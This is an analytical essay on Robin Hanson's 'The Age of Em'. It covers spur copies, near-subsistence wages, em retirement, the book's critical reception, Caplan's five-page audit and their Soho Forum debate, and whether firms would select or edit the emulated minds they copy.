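Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. An em on that schedule must earn enough in each working hour to pay for two hours of hardware, because running her brain also costs money while she sleeps or plays.

Spurs avoid most of that expense. An em makes a spur at the start of the working day. The spur works for a few hours, then ends or retires to a far slower speed. It spends nearly its whole life working, so each hour's pay needs to cover little more than one hour of hardware. This fits Hanson's estimate that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Although nobody learns anything from a spur's task, Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work and to make up most of the ems at any one time.

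Spurs would also be useful for keeping secrets. A police spur could read someone's private files and report only whether they contained evidence of a crime. Two ems who disagreed could each send a spur into a sealed system, where one spur could tell the other everything it knew and only a yes or no would come out. Hanson expects most members of the top clans to see a spur's end as a question of "Do I want to remember this?" and not as dying, though others regard it as a death.

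Alexander gives an extreme example of the idea in his review. A company lets one em take a holiday every day. Each morning it makes a thousand copies of her, which work for 24 hours before it deletes them. At any moment 99.9 per cent of the company's ems are working, yet each of them remembers a life of constant holiday. Alexander warns that any errors in this part of the review are probably his own. Hanson makes a milder claim in the book, that most ems would be working hard and most would remember "much recent leisure".

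The results are almost the same with a ten-hour shift. In the table, the original runs 24 hours a day and never works, and each copy runs only for its shift.

| Copies made each morning | Total running time (hours a day) | Hours worked | Share of running time spent working | Hardware hours per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 10 | 29% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 124 | 100 | 81% | 1.24 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 97.7% | 1.024 |
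| 1,000 | 10,024 | 10,000 | 99.8% | 1.002 |

When the cost of the original's leisure is spread over the work of a thousand copies, it adds about a quarter of one per cent to the cost of the labour. This weakens Bostrom's worry that music and play would not pay for themselves. After a month the copies would have worked 30,000 shifts, and the original, the only em left, would remember none of them.

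The leisure would exist mainly in memory, though. A copy who remembers last night's concert spends her whole separate existence at work. How good the arrangement looks depends on whether we judge her life by her memories or by the hours that she and the other copies actually run.

It also suits only some jobs. A surgeon can operate without remembering yesterday's patients, but a litigator in a two-year case has to remember earlier work on it. An original who never worked would also stop improving. Hanson expects ems to remember working hard when young, while training in many different situations. He expects them to remember more leisure only as they approach their most productive age, somewhere between 50 years and a few centuries.

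An em who did have to continue from one day to the next could still take a holiday without keeping her employer waiting long. If she ran a thousand times faster than her working speed, a week off would take ten minutes, and the hardware would cost the same as for a week at her working speed.

### How poor is "near subsistence"?

Hanson estimates that once about a thousand people had been scanned and a thousand useful mind tweaks were available, almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he pointed out that humans have lived near subsistence for most of their history, as have most animals.

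For those humans, poverty meant hunger, cold and disease, but an em on a subsistence wage would suffer none of these. She would live in virtual surroundings of what Hanson calls "spectacular" quality, without dirt or intense pain, and would never need to cook or clean. Once the software existed, a palace would cost her about as much as a hut. But she couldn't afford more time to run, for herself or for anyone else. An intelligent butler for the palace would need hardware to run on, and Hanson thinks this would usually be too expensive.

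Her spare time would depend on how close her wage was to subsistence. Peter McCluskey, a private investor who reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, asked whether Hanson meant wages 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence. He thought Hanson hinted at 50, and worried that short summaries of the book would hide the difference. A commenter below the review, who appears to be Hanson, conceded the point and guessed that 10 per cent is typical, with variation between individuals.

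Suppose an em earning exactly a subsistence wage must work 12 hours a day to pay for her hardware, and can take any extra pay as time off. If her wage were 1 per cent above subsistence, she could stop about seven minutes early. At 10 per cent she could stop a little over an hour early, and at 50 per cent she could work an eight-hour day. McCluskey was right to press the question, because a reader who would pity an em at 1 per cent might think an em at 50 per cent was doing quite well.

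McCluskey reads Hanson as expecting ems to restrain wage competition somewhat, though less than they would like. He also doubts Hanson's claim that wealth per em would fall greatly. He thinks we could just as well describe ems as richer than people today but with high living expenses, and that there is no objective unit of value we could use to decide which description is correct.

Hanson says that it can be good to be rich even if it isn't hell to be poor. He ends his summary of the forecast by claiming that most ems would think it good to be an em, though whether they would be right is a harder question.

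### Growing old slowly

The margin above subsistence would also pay for an em's retirement. Hanson assumes that an emulated brain, like a human one, would become less flexible with experience, so that after a century or so of work an em could no longer compete with younger ones. It would then have to end or retire to a slower speed. Spurs could also retire. Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) describes a spur that might work for only a few minutes in exchange for a long retirement in a slow, low-power mode.

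Living slowly would be very cheap. In an example from Alexander's review, an em who costs 100 dollars a year to run at human speed has saved 10 dollars. At a thousandth of that speed she costs 10 cents a year, which a bond paying 1 per cent a year on her savings covers indefinitely. If she had been earning 10 per cent above subsistence, she could have saved the 10 dollars in one year of her own time.

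A spur that earned the same margin over one ten-hour shift would have only about one cent to retire on. At 1 per cent interest, that would keep it running at about a millionth of human speed, so a calendar year would feel like half a minute. Interest rates would surely be higher in an economy that doubled every month, so both retirees could probably afford to run faster.

Retired ems would still depend on what came after the age of ems. An em at a thousandth of human speed would live through the whole two-year era in less than 18 hours, and one at human speed in two years. Hanson says that retirees could live as long as em civilisation lasted, and that a collapse or a big revolution could kill them. He hopes that the institutions the strong use to keep the peace among themselves would also protect the slow, including humans living on their investments. This protection matters more to a retiree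 than to a worker, who would finish a century-long career in about five weeks.

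## How did reviewers and rationalists receive Hanson's forecast?

By Hanson's account, most readers found *The Age of Em* too strange, while a minority who expected rapid progress in AI found it not strange enough. In his Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, he wrote that those who found it too strange mostly kept quiet. He had heard privately of many who planned to cover the book before they fully realised what it was about. The published reviews therefore probably make its reception look more favourable than it was.

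### Press and journals

The neuroscientist Daniel Levitin liked the book very much, though he thought the future it described looked grim. Overcoming Bias' *Wall Street Journal on Age of Em* quotes him as saying that Hanson had anticipated all his objections, even the unscientific one that it sounds creepy. Overcoming Bias' *Age of Em Criticism* collects other early responses. Zoe Williams of the Guardian used the book to ask how a world without work would share its resources, and the economist Tyler Cowen valued it less as a forecast than as indirect commentary on the present.

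Bostrom told The Chronicle of Higher Education, which profiled Hanson in October 2016, that Hanson was "perhaps the most original thinker out there in the social sciences today".

The podcaster who runs Singularity Weblog called *The Age of Em* the best worst book he had read in a long while. He liked Hanson and admired the writing, but he thought the book described a utopia of efficiency in which economics was no longer a means to an end.

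Academic reviewers were more measured. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum 2017). He wrote that it described an em world in far more detail than any other work, but recommended using it as an encyclopedia because readers could get bogged down if they read it straight through. He doubted that humans would keep their wealth, because ems so much smarter than us could trick or threaten us out of it. In *Baum on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that less clever people have usually kept their property, and that wealth and intelligence are only weakly correlated today. But clever people today have no more time to plan than anyone else, whereas an em at Hanson's typical speed would have nearly three years to plan for every human day.

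Steve Fuller, reviewing the book for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, feared neglect more than trickery. He thought ems might become so different from us that they would understand our needs as poorly as we understand those of other primates. Hanson quoted the review on Overcoming Bias and conceded that, with enough change, ems could come to see humans much as we see animals.

### What the rationalists accepted

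The rationalists, a loose online community interested in reasoning, forecasting and AI, grew up partly around Hanson's blog and had been arguing with him for years. Scott Alexander, who had read Hanson since about 2008, wrote in his Slate Star Codex review that few people had influenced his thinking more. He highly recommended the book, partly as an introduction to ideas that had taken him years to absorb from the blog. He listed some of its oddest predictions, such as millimetre-high people and careers that last a fraction of a second, and said that all of it made sense.

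In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson said that Alexander had accepted "pretty much all" of the book's claims within its main focus, which is what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change. He said they differed only on how likely that was and how good the result would be. This slightly overstated their agreement. Alexander called the book "probably wrong", partly because he expected employers to edit ems until they were hardly human, which contradicts Hanson's own prediction about an em world.

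Peter McCluskey fits Hanson's description better. He accepted most of the analysis and doubted mainly its starting assumptions. He was least sure that human intelligence is so hard to understand that ems would live through many centuries of their own time before anyone built its equal from scratch. He also noted that Hanson treats superintelligent software as unlikely in this period but doesn't say what people should do about a modest chance of a huge disaster. McCluskey still thought the scenario worth studying, even if its probability was well below 50 per cent.

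Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the technical reference on emulation with Bostrom, predicted in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that the book would become a classic because it gave people so much to disagree with. He thought Hanson did too little to show that emulation was plausible. He found the economic core stronger, because anything that turns capital almost directly into labour should speed up growth enormously, whether the new workers are ems or other software.

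### Would ordinary AI arrive first?

As Alexander reports the argument, Hanson grants that AI researchers generally expect human-level machines in less than fifty years, sooner than his own rough date of a century for ems. But he relies on experienced researchers he met informally, who told him that their own fields had covered perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in the previous twenty years. At that pace, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, though Alexander gives Hanson's conclusion as at least 400.

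Alexander complained in his Slate Star Codex review that Hanson held AI and brain emulation to different standards. Hanson had set aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, yet for emulation he seemed to have asked no neuroscientists and cited a few enthusiastic futurists. Alexander also expected AI research to speed up as more money went into it. Hanson had argued in the book that extra funding usually produces a much less than proportional increase in progress, but Alexander found that the source he cited was a study of government spending on crop research.

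He also argued from the history of engineering that people would probably build thinking machines before they could copy a brain, since even slavishly copying biology is very hard. People built cars without imitating muscle fibres, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane didn't flap its wings. In 2016 computers could beat chess grandmasters, while OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm, was still reluctant to claim that its simulation closely resembled a living worm.

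Hanson didn't contest these points in his reply to Alexander. He called the likelihood of the scenario an auxiliary topic, on which he claimed less expertise. He defended the related assumption that brains would stay too obscure to redesign. In a mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), he compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, without the readable source code. He argued that even someone with dozens of such programs would struggle to extract a clean, general one. His correspondent, Rafal Smigrodzki, answered that brains are modular and organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles, which researchers could learn. Hanson replied that nobody knows either claim to be true. He was right, but his own assumption is unproven for the same reason.

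Ten years later, Alexander's side of the argument looks much stronger. AI systems built from scratch now write software, translate documents and pass professional exams, and nobody has emulated a mouse. Expectations have changed quickly. In October 2016, a commenter on one of Caplan's Econlib posts predicted that human translators would keep their jobs until the technique behind machine translation changed completely, which he expected to take many decades or possibly centuries. His example was "if the baby does not drink the milk, boil it", where a translator needs knowledge of the world to understand that "it" means the milk. Language models now handle such sentences routinely.

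These advances don't strictly refute an estimate of 200 to 400 years, because machines still fall short of people in some kinds of work, but the estimate could now be right only if progress nearly stopped. The researchers Hanson spoke to may have judged their past twenty years accurately, but their judgement was a poor guide to the next ten.

Hanson later defended the forecast by arguing that ems would keep many jobs alongside other software. This defence does not require emulation to come first, but it does require that copied humans can do some work more cheaply than programs designed for it. The cost of running ems would have to fall a very long way before they became affordable, so rival software would have plenty of time to take the work. Even if Hanson is wrong on this point, the wage argument would still hold, because cheap AI workers would undercut humans just as cheap ems would.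 His forecasts about clans, spurs and retirement would fail, because they describe ems, who would be rare or would never exist.

### Could an economy double every month?

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason and a close friend, called this forecast the book's craziest claim. Hanson had supported it partly by citing a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took as long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Caplan objected at Econlib that hundreds of bottlenecks slow real growth. Zoning rules alone might be enough to slow it, and natural resources and good locations could also run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan gave the forecast almost no chance to begin with and thought Hanson's evidence was far too weak to change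 that. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the annual growth rate.

Hanson replied that a farmer could have said the same about industry. He argued that obstacles probably delayed each past jump in growth, but people eventually overcame them, and the first city or nation to remove them might quickly dominate the world. He suspected that Caplan would have given human flight equally poor odds in 1850.

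Caplan soon went further and wrote that the global economy would never double even in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a founder of the rationalist community, challenged him in the comments at Econlib, asking which infrastructure bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year and mentioning factories that work at the molecular scale. That is a good reply to "never", but it doesn't show that the economy would grow that fast in the first months after emulation, with the factories and laws that existed then.

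Energy could limit the growth Hanson forecasts. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about nine thousand times the rate at which humanity uses energy. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy that doubled every month would need all of that sunlight after about thirteen months. When Fuller raised a similar worry, Hanson replied that an em would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed, and that he doubted energy would limit growth within a year or two. He may be right about the early months, but growth could continue at that rate through the second year only if output grew far faster than energy use or the economy drew power from beyond the Earth.

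One of Caplan's readers asked what would be doubling. Hanson answered that it would mostly be the things ems need to subsist, so nearly all the growth would be in the number of ems.

An em's wage hardly depends on who is right about the growth rate, since copying could outpace the supply of well-paid jobs either way. The growth rate matters much more to humans who live on investments. If their savings grew in step with the economy, 100 dollars would become about 1.7 billion dollars after two years of monthly doubling, 400 dollars after two years of yearly doubling, and about 110 dollars after two years at today's pace.

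### Does the detail outrun the evidence?

Hanson defends long-range forecasting partly by citing a study of a thousand technology forecasts that did better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead, and an article from 1900 in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander thought only Watkins had attempted anything comparable to forecasting an entire future society. He judged eight of Watkins's 28 predictions at least somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures across the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q.

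Alexander linked the missing letters to a weakness in Hanson's method. Watkins assumed that people would drop whatever was inefficient, and Hanson often assumes that a more competitive world would adopt better institutions. Several pages of the book concern prediction markets, which Hanson has promoted for decades. In these markets, people bet on future events, and the prices reveal what they collectively expect. Baum noticed the same tendency and suspected that Hanson had built his hopes for our society into his picture of the ems. Hanson replied that futurists routinely assume better machines but not better social arrangements, and that competition should improve both. The general principle is reasonable, but we can't use it to predict which arrangements would win.

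Hanson makes many of his smaller predictions by applying research findings about humans to ems. In one passage Alexander quotes, Hanson reports that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute and that rest restores it ten times as fast. People should therefore rest for about a tenth of the working day, with an hour or two between breaks, so Hanson expects many spurs to last about an hour. The reasoning could well be right, but it depends on a figure that a single successful mind tweak might change.

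Baum objected that Hanson's prediction of large em cities rested partly on a press article about Amazon's data centres. Hanson replied that, in standard urban economics, traffic congestion is one of the main forces that limit the size of cities. Ems who met in virtual reality would cause very little congestion, he argued, but would still have most of the usual reasons to cluster. This seems a better argument than the one Baum criticised.

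Futurists usually write several scenarios to show readers the range of possible futures. Hanson wrote one, and Sandberg warned that every added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. He treated the scenario as a vivid, typical example of many similar futures. To judge how much of it to trust, he suggested looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would overturn a conclusion, such as one that would make lives precious again.

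### The five-page audit

Caplan's main complaint was that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and own the copies as slaves. He also thought that Hanson had quietly assumed ems were as human as we are, while claiming to leave the philosophy of mind alone. He said a neutral author would have given about half of the book to biological humans, whereas Hanson gave them perhaps 2 per cent. Hanson replied that very little would happen to biological humans in a year or two.

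Hanson asked Caplan to estimate how accurate the book was, measured against standard academic theories, compared with what other social science professors could manage. Replying at Econlib, Caplan put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for the number of forecasts. Caplan also said that if his own view of which people would be copied was right, at least 90 per cent of the details were wrong.

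Hanson didn't believe that so much depended on how docile ems were, and he challenged Caplan on Twitter to check five random pages. Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, three of the book's six parts. In *Hanson's Predictions*, published on Bet On It, he quoted 23 passages and answered each.

Caplan judged the book "only 80% wrong". He agreed that successful teams of ems could be copied whole and would quickly displace weaker firms, and that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. He disagreed that well-designed computers would protect ems from theft and disease, since computer viruses might trouble them as germs trouble us. Hanson had predicted that members of a large clan would feel secure in their identity, and that ems who never fell physically ill might plead temporary mental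 illness to escape social obligations. Caplan replied that robot-like ems would have little personality and no wish to make excuses.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson did his own count of Caplan's verdicts on 23 passages from the book. He excluded four because Caplan had said he couldn't judge one, had disputed only the word "participate" in another and, in Hanson's view, had misread two more. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12, which made the book 63 per cent wrong by his judgment. Hanson traced six of the rejections to the assumption that ems would be robot-like. Without it, he said, Caplan would have found the book only 31 per cent wrong.

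| Way of counting | Judged wrong | Out of | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan's own estimate | – | – | 80% |
| Every passage Caplan did not accept | 16 | 23 | 70% |
| Hanson's recount | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| Recount, with the six "robot-like" rejections left out | 6 | 13 | 46% |
| Recount, with those six counted as correct | 6 | 19 | 32% |

Hanson's 31 per cent is the last row, rounded down. It assumes that Caplan would have accepted all six passages if he had shared Hanson's view of the ems. Leaving them out is more neutral and gives 46 per cent. Hanson also counted the seven acceptances generously. Caplan's comment on three of them was "Very vague, but ok". On another, he said that the friendly relations Hanson expected between humans and ems were basically right only if the ems were robot-like.

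But Hanson probably understated how much of the dispute came from that one assumption. He listed two more rejections separately, as disagreements about how much of the economy humans would own. Yet Caplan rejected one because he thought humans would own the ems, and the other because he thought robot-like ems would serve fabulously wealthy humans. So eight of the 12 rejections depend on what kind of people the ems would be.

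The audit measured one critic's agreement with the book, and it covered so few passages that changing a single verdict would move the result by about five percentage points. Hanson had asked for the book to be judged against the academic literature, and he pointed out that Caplan had cited none. He had found dozens of articles on what makes workers productive, and none claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan to name any article that did.

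### The Soho Forum debate

On 17 October 2016, Hanson and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum, a debating series in New York. The resolution was "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages." Hanson argued for it and Caplan against.

Caplan and Hanson spent part of the evening on the meaning of "dominate". Caplan wrote afterwards that he was surprised by how weak Hanson's definition was, roughly that robots would be the most important part of the economy. When Caplan pressed him, Hanson said that tractors already dominate farming and that Mark Zuckerberg does not dominate Facebook. In that sense, robots could dominate a world in which human shareholders still gave the orders.

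The sharper disagreement was again about whom people would copy. In *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Skenazy (2016) reports that Hanson said chief executives would want the most brilliant workers. Caplan replied that nobody would choose to copy people who might one day want to kill us. Humans had bred gentle dogs from fierce wolves, he said, and would do the same with ems. He also doubted that many people would volunteer for a scan that sliced up their brains. Hanson thought the idea would seem more attractive once many others had done it and their ems talked and behaved like the people they had been.

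Caplan had already calculated that if each generation of ems in Hanson's version had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over a calendar year would be about 40 per cent. That figure requires about a hundred generations a year. If a generation meant one century-long career at Hanson's typical speed, there would be ten a year and the risk would be about 5 per cent. Caplan expected the risk to rise as later generations of ems grew more distant from the humans they came from.

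Caplan reported that Hanson admitted in the debate to a 30 per cent chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented below the post that he had meant at most 30 per cent and wasn't sure what he had said. Even as an upper limit, 30 per cent is startling from the more optimistic forecaster, and readers of his book, where he hopes humans will enjoy a comfortable retirement, could easily miss this risk.

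The organisers polled the audience before and after. Skenazy reports that the same number of people switched from yes to no as from no to yes.

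## Would competition select people who enjoy their work, or edit out everything else?

Hanson and Caplan argued about which people employers would copy, but an employer could also change the people it copied. A firm that wanted an accountant who never tired of ledgers could use selection, searching through millions of accountants for one who loved ledgers and copying her unchanged. Or it could use editing, copying its most accurate accountant and adjusting her emulated brain until she cared about nothing but ledgers.

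Hanson is optimistic mostly because he expects employers to select people who already love demanding work and to change them very little, whereas the bleakest forecasts, including Scott Alexander's, depend on editing the emulated minds.

Suppose the best accountants also happen to be funny. A firm that selects which accountants to emulate copies the whole person, so it gets the humour whether or not the humour helps with the accounts. A firm that edits its emulations can turn the humour down. If the accounts are just as good and the emulation costs less to run, the firm has no reason to turn the humour up again. Selection therefore preserves any trait that correlates with skill, while editing preserves only traits that contribute to the work. Much of Hanson's evidence shows that certain traits correlate with productivity today, so it supports his forecast only as long as employers mostly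 select rather than edit.

### The people Hanson expects

Hanson expects the most copied people to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, calm and gritty. He also expects them to be married, religious and good at getting up early, because people like that are more productive now. Marriage might make workers steadier, or reliable people might be more likely both to marry and to work well. An employer who only chooses which people to copy wouldn't need to know which explanation is right.

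Hanson's ems are recognisable people. Teams under heavy pressure would swear, insult and tease one another, and ems might sing together more than we do. Because an em's clan would give her a secure identity, she would put her energy into identifying with her job, team and colleagues. The review in Reason noted that love, friendship, sex, ritual and conflict survive in the book's world. Hanson thinks ems might be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting than we are, but are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely.

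He also expects most ems to be near the age at which they work best, and so to have the temperament of older people. They would prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments, trust more and lie less. Part of his evidence on peak age, which Slate Star Codex quotes, comes from the economist David Galenson's research on artists. Among artists who work by trial and error, painters do their best work at about 46 to 52, novelists at 38 to 50 and film directors at 45 to 63. Artists who start from a clear idea peak earlier, with painters at about 24 to 34, novelists at 29 to 40 and film directors at 27 to 43.

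These figures support a peak in middle age for one way of working and a peak nearer thirty for another, so the typical em's temperament would depend on what employers wanted done. They also combine the effects of experience with those of an ageing body, which an em would not have. Hanson may be right that some ems might peak after a century or more, but nobody has observed a mind with that much experience.

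Selecting for skill could also select for enjoyment. Hanson says that productive people are happier. Even a weak link between the two would matter a lot, because employers would choose so few people. The table assumes that skill and enjoyment of work both follow bell curves, and that employers pick the thousand most skilled of eight billion people. A correlation of 1 means that skill and enjoyment always rise together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

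| Correlation between skill and enjoyment | Average chosen worker enjoys the work more than | Chosen workers who enjoy it less than the average person would |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% of people | 5% |
| 0.1 | 70% of people | 30% |
| 0 | 50% of people | 50% |
| −0.1 | 30% of people | 70% |
| −0.3 | 5% of people | 95% |

Real abilities may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so the exact percentages mean little. But the table shows that a small positive correlation between ability and enjoyment would fill the economy with enthusiasts, while a small negative one would fill it with people who liked the work less than most of us would.

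The correlation between productivity and happiness found in human workers could also change in ems. Productive people may be happy partly because success brings them money and admiration, but Hanson expects nearly all ems to earn about the same. A commenter on his Overcoming Bias post about workaholics suggested that they are often trying to rise above other people, which would be hard for someone with billions of copies. An employer might then prefer a person who enjoyed work less but didn't mind being "nothing special". Another commenter distinguished workaholics who enjoy their work from those who use it to cope with something else. An employer who selected on results alone would copy both kinds, since both get the work done.

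Caplan raised a broader objection in Econlib. Hanson often reasons that because ems are copies of humans, they will typically behave as humans typically do in the same situation. But if employers copied only a tiny, hand-picked sample, what is typical of humans might not be typical of ems. The objection holds even if employers didn't pick the robot-like people Caplan expected, and Hanson can answer it only with evidence about the exceptional people he expects employers to copy.

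### Would maximally efficient work be fun?

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of his chapter on multipolar scenarios, Bostrom warns readers against imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. He thinks it slightly more relevant that people today are mostly fairly happy. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, just above "quite happy". When researchers ask how often people have recently felt good or bad, the average is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1.

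Bostrom doesn't think we can extend these results to ems, because their circumstances would differ from ours. They might work much harder, but they would have no aches, hunger or disease. More importantly, he thinks the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery would make an em's mood easy to adjust, so an em could feel wonderful in a miserable job or dreadful in a palace. In the economy he is considering, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood was most productive.

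The limited mind tweaks Hanson describes would be enough for Bostrom's argument, because many psychiatric drugs already change mood. Nobody would need to understand the brain well enough to redesign it.

One hopeful argument is that happiness must be useful, since humans evolved to be moderately happy in most times and places. Bostrom answers that what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help edited workers in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a signal. People who seemed healthy, well liked and confident about the future would have been more popular, so evolution may have made us more cheerful than our work required. Whether joy survived might then depend on whether cheerfulness remained a useful signal. That possibility is awkward for Hanson, who expects ems to show off less than we do because they would be poorer and would know one another better.

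Bostrom also suggests that happy people might waste energy or be more prone to flights of fancy that employers don't want. The most productive attitude in most jobs, he says, might be "a sullen or anxious fixation" on finishing the work without mistakes. He asks the reader to imagine running up a steep treadmill with aching muscles and gasping lungs, 49 years from the next break, which will also be the runner's death. He claims only that nobody can rule out such a life for ems. He gives equal weight to the possibility that joyful eagerness would be the most productive state in most jobs.

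His worse possibility requires misery to be more productive than happiness. If a cheerful accountant and a gloomy one did equally good work at the same cost, the owner would gain nothing by choosing the gloomy one. Even a little concern for the firm's reputation would then favour the cheerful one, as would an accountant's refusal to be copied while gloomy. But if gloom made accountants even 2 per cent more productive, firms with thin profits would find it hard to choose cheerful ones.

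Pleasant surroundings raise a similar problem. In the reading group's discussion *Superintelligence 18*, a commenter argued that ems who cared about luxury would lose to ems who ignored it and focused entirely on the job. Someone who was evidently Hanson replied that the surroundings would have to be "not overly distracting" but could still be luxurious. Virtual scenery is cheap, so competition need not eliminate a beautiful view unless looking at it slows the em down.

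### Alexander's drugged workers

In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander accepts Hanson's idea that em minds could be tweaked and asks how far employers would take it. He thinks the tweaks would be much stronger and more versatile than today's psychiatric drugs. A drug spreads through the whole brain and can harm the rest of the body, which limits the dose. An em has no body to harm, and a tweak could change one small region of its brain.

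Research would also be much easier. Scientists today can't open a living person's brain and experiment on it, because they would probably kill the person and break the law. An em's brain would be a file, and Alexander points out that researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of the same em and restore any that died from a backup. At Hanson's typical speed of a thousand times human, a trial lasting ten years for the ems would finish in less than four days.

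Sexuality would be an obvious thing to edit out. Hanson wrote that ems might suppress theirs, since they don't need it to reproduce and it takes up time and attention. He thought the effect might resemble castration, perhaps with an on-off switch the em controlled. Alexander replied that he could already suppress sexuality with a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, and expected it to happen "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em".

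The passage Alexander quotes gives only part of Hanson's view, though. Hanson thinks demand for sex and romance would probably persist, and in the book he assumes that ems would keep modestly strong desires for both, even if much weaker ones than ours. He assumes this because these desires lie deep in human nature and because a world without them would be harder to analyse. The second reason makes the assumption convenient but isn't evidence about what ems would be like.

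Alexander then turns to stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate. Their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. Neither would matter much to an employer that could apply the effect to chosen parts of the brain, remove it at will and reload any worker who went wrong. Alexander expects employers to keep all their workers on such tweaks all the time. He mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy on the job. Alexander thinks the employer would just increase this em's dose instead of deleting it.

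Alexander's last step is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. Surgeons can already do it crudely, but in an em it would take a line of code. If ems controlled their own reward centres, he says, questions about their leisure would become irrelevant, because they could feel as good as they liked at any time. If their bosses had control, they could make work the only thing that felt good. Combined with constant stimulants, this could produce workers who never think, or want to think, about anything but the task in front of them. Alexander wrote that such ems would "no more fall in love than an automobile would eat hay and whinny".

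On this argument, employers wouldn't have to force anyone. Alexander notes that an em economy could ignore the 99 per cent of people who were horrified and copy the 1 per cent who didn't mind. A commenter in *Superintelligence 18* argued that some people care so little about their copies that they would agree to copying on almost any terms. The copies would then wake up in a low-wage economy, and some would agree to extensive experiments on their minds if the alternative was starvation. Selection could thus provide subjects who consent to editing, though whether we should call them willing is a question about slavery as well as psychology.

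Alexander's case for stimulants is stronger than his case for reward control. A boss who controls a worker's reward centre must still know when to reward her. That is easy when she checks invoices, because the boss can count her errors. But a boss may need two years to find out whether a litigator's strategy was good, and if the boss rewarded her for looking busy, she would learn to want to look busy. Companies already have this problem with bonuses, and a more powerful reward would make it worse.

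### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Alexander on Overcoming Bias by pointing to Alexander himself, who worked full time as a psychiatrist and also wrote long, careful essays. Hanson doubted that Alexander would be much more productive if he took drugs that made him forget sex and kept his mind from wandering. He thought there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is".

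Hanson accused Alexander of underestimating the usefulness of human behaviour. Our habits and the parts of our minds behind them survived because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks employers would do better to repair and repurpose them than to throw most of them out. A wandering mind takes attention from the current task, but it also searches for hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who only do their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and understand office politics, and love and sex help people form relationships. Hanson also said that workers who take breaks are more productive, and that this doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation.

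Hanson's claim about breaks is the easiest to check. Simon Fraser University (2022), reporting on research into work breaks, says that breaks don't harm employees' performance and can improve some measures of it. What people do during a break seems to matter more than how long it lasts. This is weaker than the "robust productivity gains" Hanson describes, but it would still support his argument, because if breaks don't reduce output, an em who took them would cost no more to employ than one who didn't.

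Motivation seems to matter more than he allows. Researchers writing in Medical Xpress (2024) conclude that mental fatigue is largely psychological and that setting goals can change it. They describe a test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised in the Second World War, when the armed forces wanted to know why radar operators lost focus. Volunteers watched a large clock hand for up to two hours and reported the rare moments when it jumped twice the usual distance. Their performance fell sharply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

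Hanson assumes a steady decline of 0.1 per cent a minute and expects many spurs to last an hour. But if fatigue usually follows Mackworth's pattern, an em watching a screen for faults would need to start afresh well before the hour ended. And if goals can reduce fatigue, a tweak that made the worker care more about the task might also reduce it, which would support Alexander's view.

Copying would let employers avoid paying for most breaks, as it would for holidays. A spur copied from a rested original could end when she got tired, and the next spur would start just as rested. Breaks would remain a deeply rooted part of being productive, as Hanson says, but most working ems would only remember taking them.

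The same reasoning weakens his defence of wandering minds and friendship, since spurs would do most of the work. If a spur checks a contract for an hour and thinks of a better way to draft contracts, the idea disappears with her unless she reports it. She has no career to advance and little time to make friends. An employer would lose little by giving her a strong stimulant. It might not gain much either, since an hour of fatigue lowers her output by only about 3 per cent on average, but even a 3 per cent gain would matter in an economy with wages near cost.

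The original needs far more of her humanity because she continues from day to day, learns new skills, works with the same colleagues for years and decides which tasks are worth doing. Her employer could leave her mind alone and apply stimulants only to her spurs, much as Hanson suggests that ems might switch their sexuality off and on. Hanson would then be right about the people the economy depended on, while Alexander would be close to right about most of the ems running at any moment, though each of them would remember an ordinary life.

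### A ten per cent saving

A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander argued that editing ems would be too profitable for anyone to prevent. If an edited em did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, the commenter wrote, her copies could take over an industry. The researchers who edited her could charge 5 per cent of the copies' wages as a licence fee until somebody produced a better em.

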